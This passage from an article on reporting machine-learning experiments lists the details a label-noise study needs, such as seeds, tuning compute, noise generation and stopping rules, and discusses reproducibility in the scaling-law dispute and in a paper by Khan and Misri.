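| Unique examples, batch size, updates and epochs | Match epochs, updates or compute |
| Test accuracy at several training lengths | Check whether the ranking changes |
| Accuracy on correctly labeled and mislabeled training examples at the same points | Match memorization |
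| Clean controls for every size and training length | Calculate the drop, the error ratio and the interaction |
| Settings tried, ranges, number of trials and tuning compute | Judge whether the search favored one size |
| Result of every seed | Estimate the uncertainty |
| How the noise was generated, whether it stayed fixed, and the noisy labels themselves | Repeat the experiment with the same errors |
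| Stopping rule and source of the validation labels | Detect bias in the choice of checkpoint |

The scaling dispute shows the value of such details. Pearce and Song found their main explanation using only information published in the two original papers, though they had to approximate the sizes of Kaplan and colleagues' models because the paper did not list them. Researchers checking Hoffmann and colleagues' fit could reconstruct only part of the data.

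Khan and Misri's paper reports more of what readers need. It lists every run, gives the number of updates and seeds for each dataset size, and discloses that, besides the four runs on the full clean dataset, a time limit allowed only 15 of the 35 planned runs. It also compares models on the same test items, which measures differences more precisely than comparing two separate accuracies. Under one kind of label noise, 13.9% of answers changed, but two clean models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 9.5% of the test items, so the noise did not cause all of the changes.
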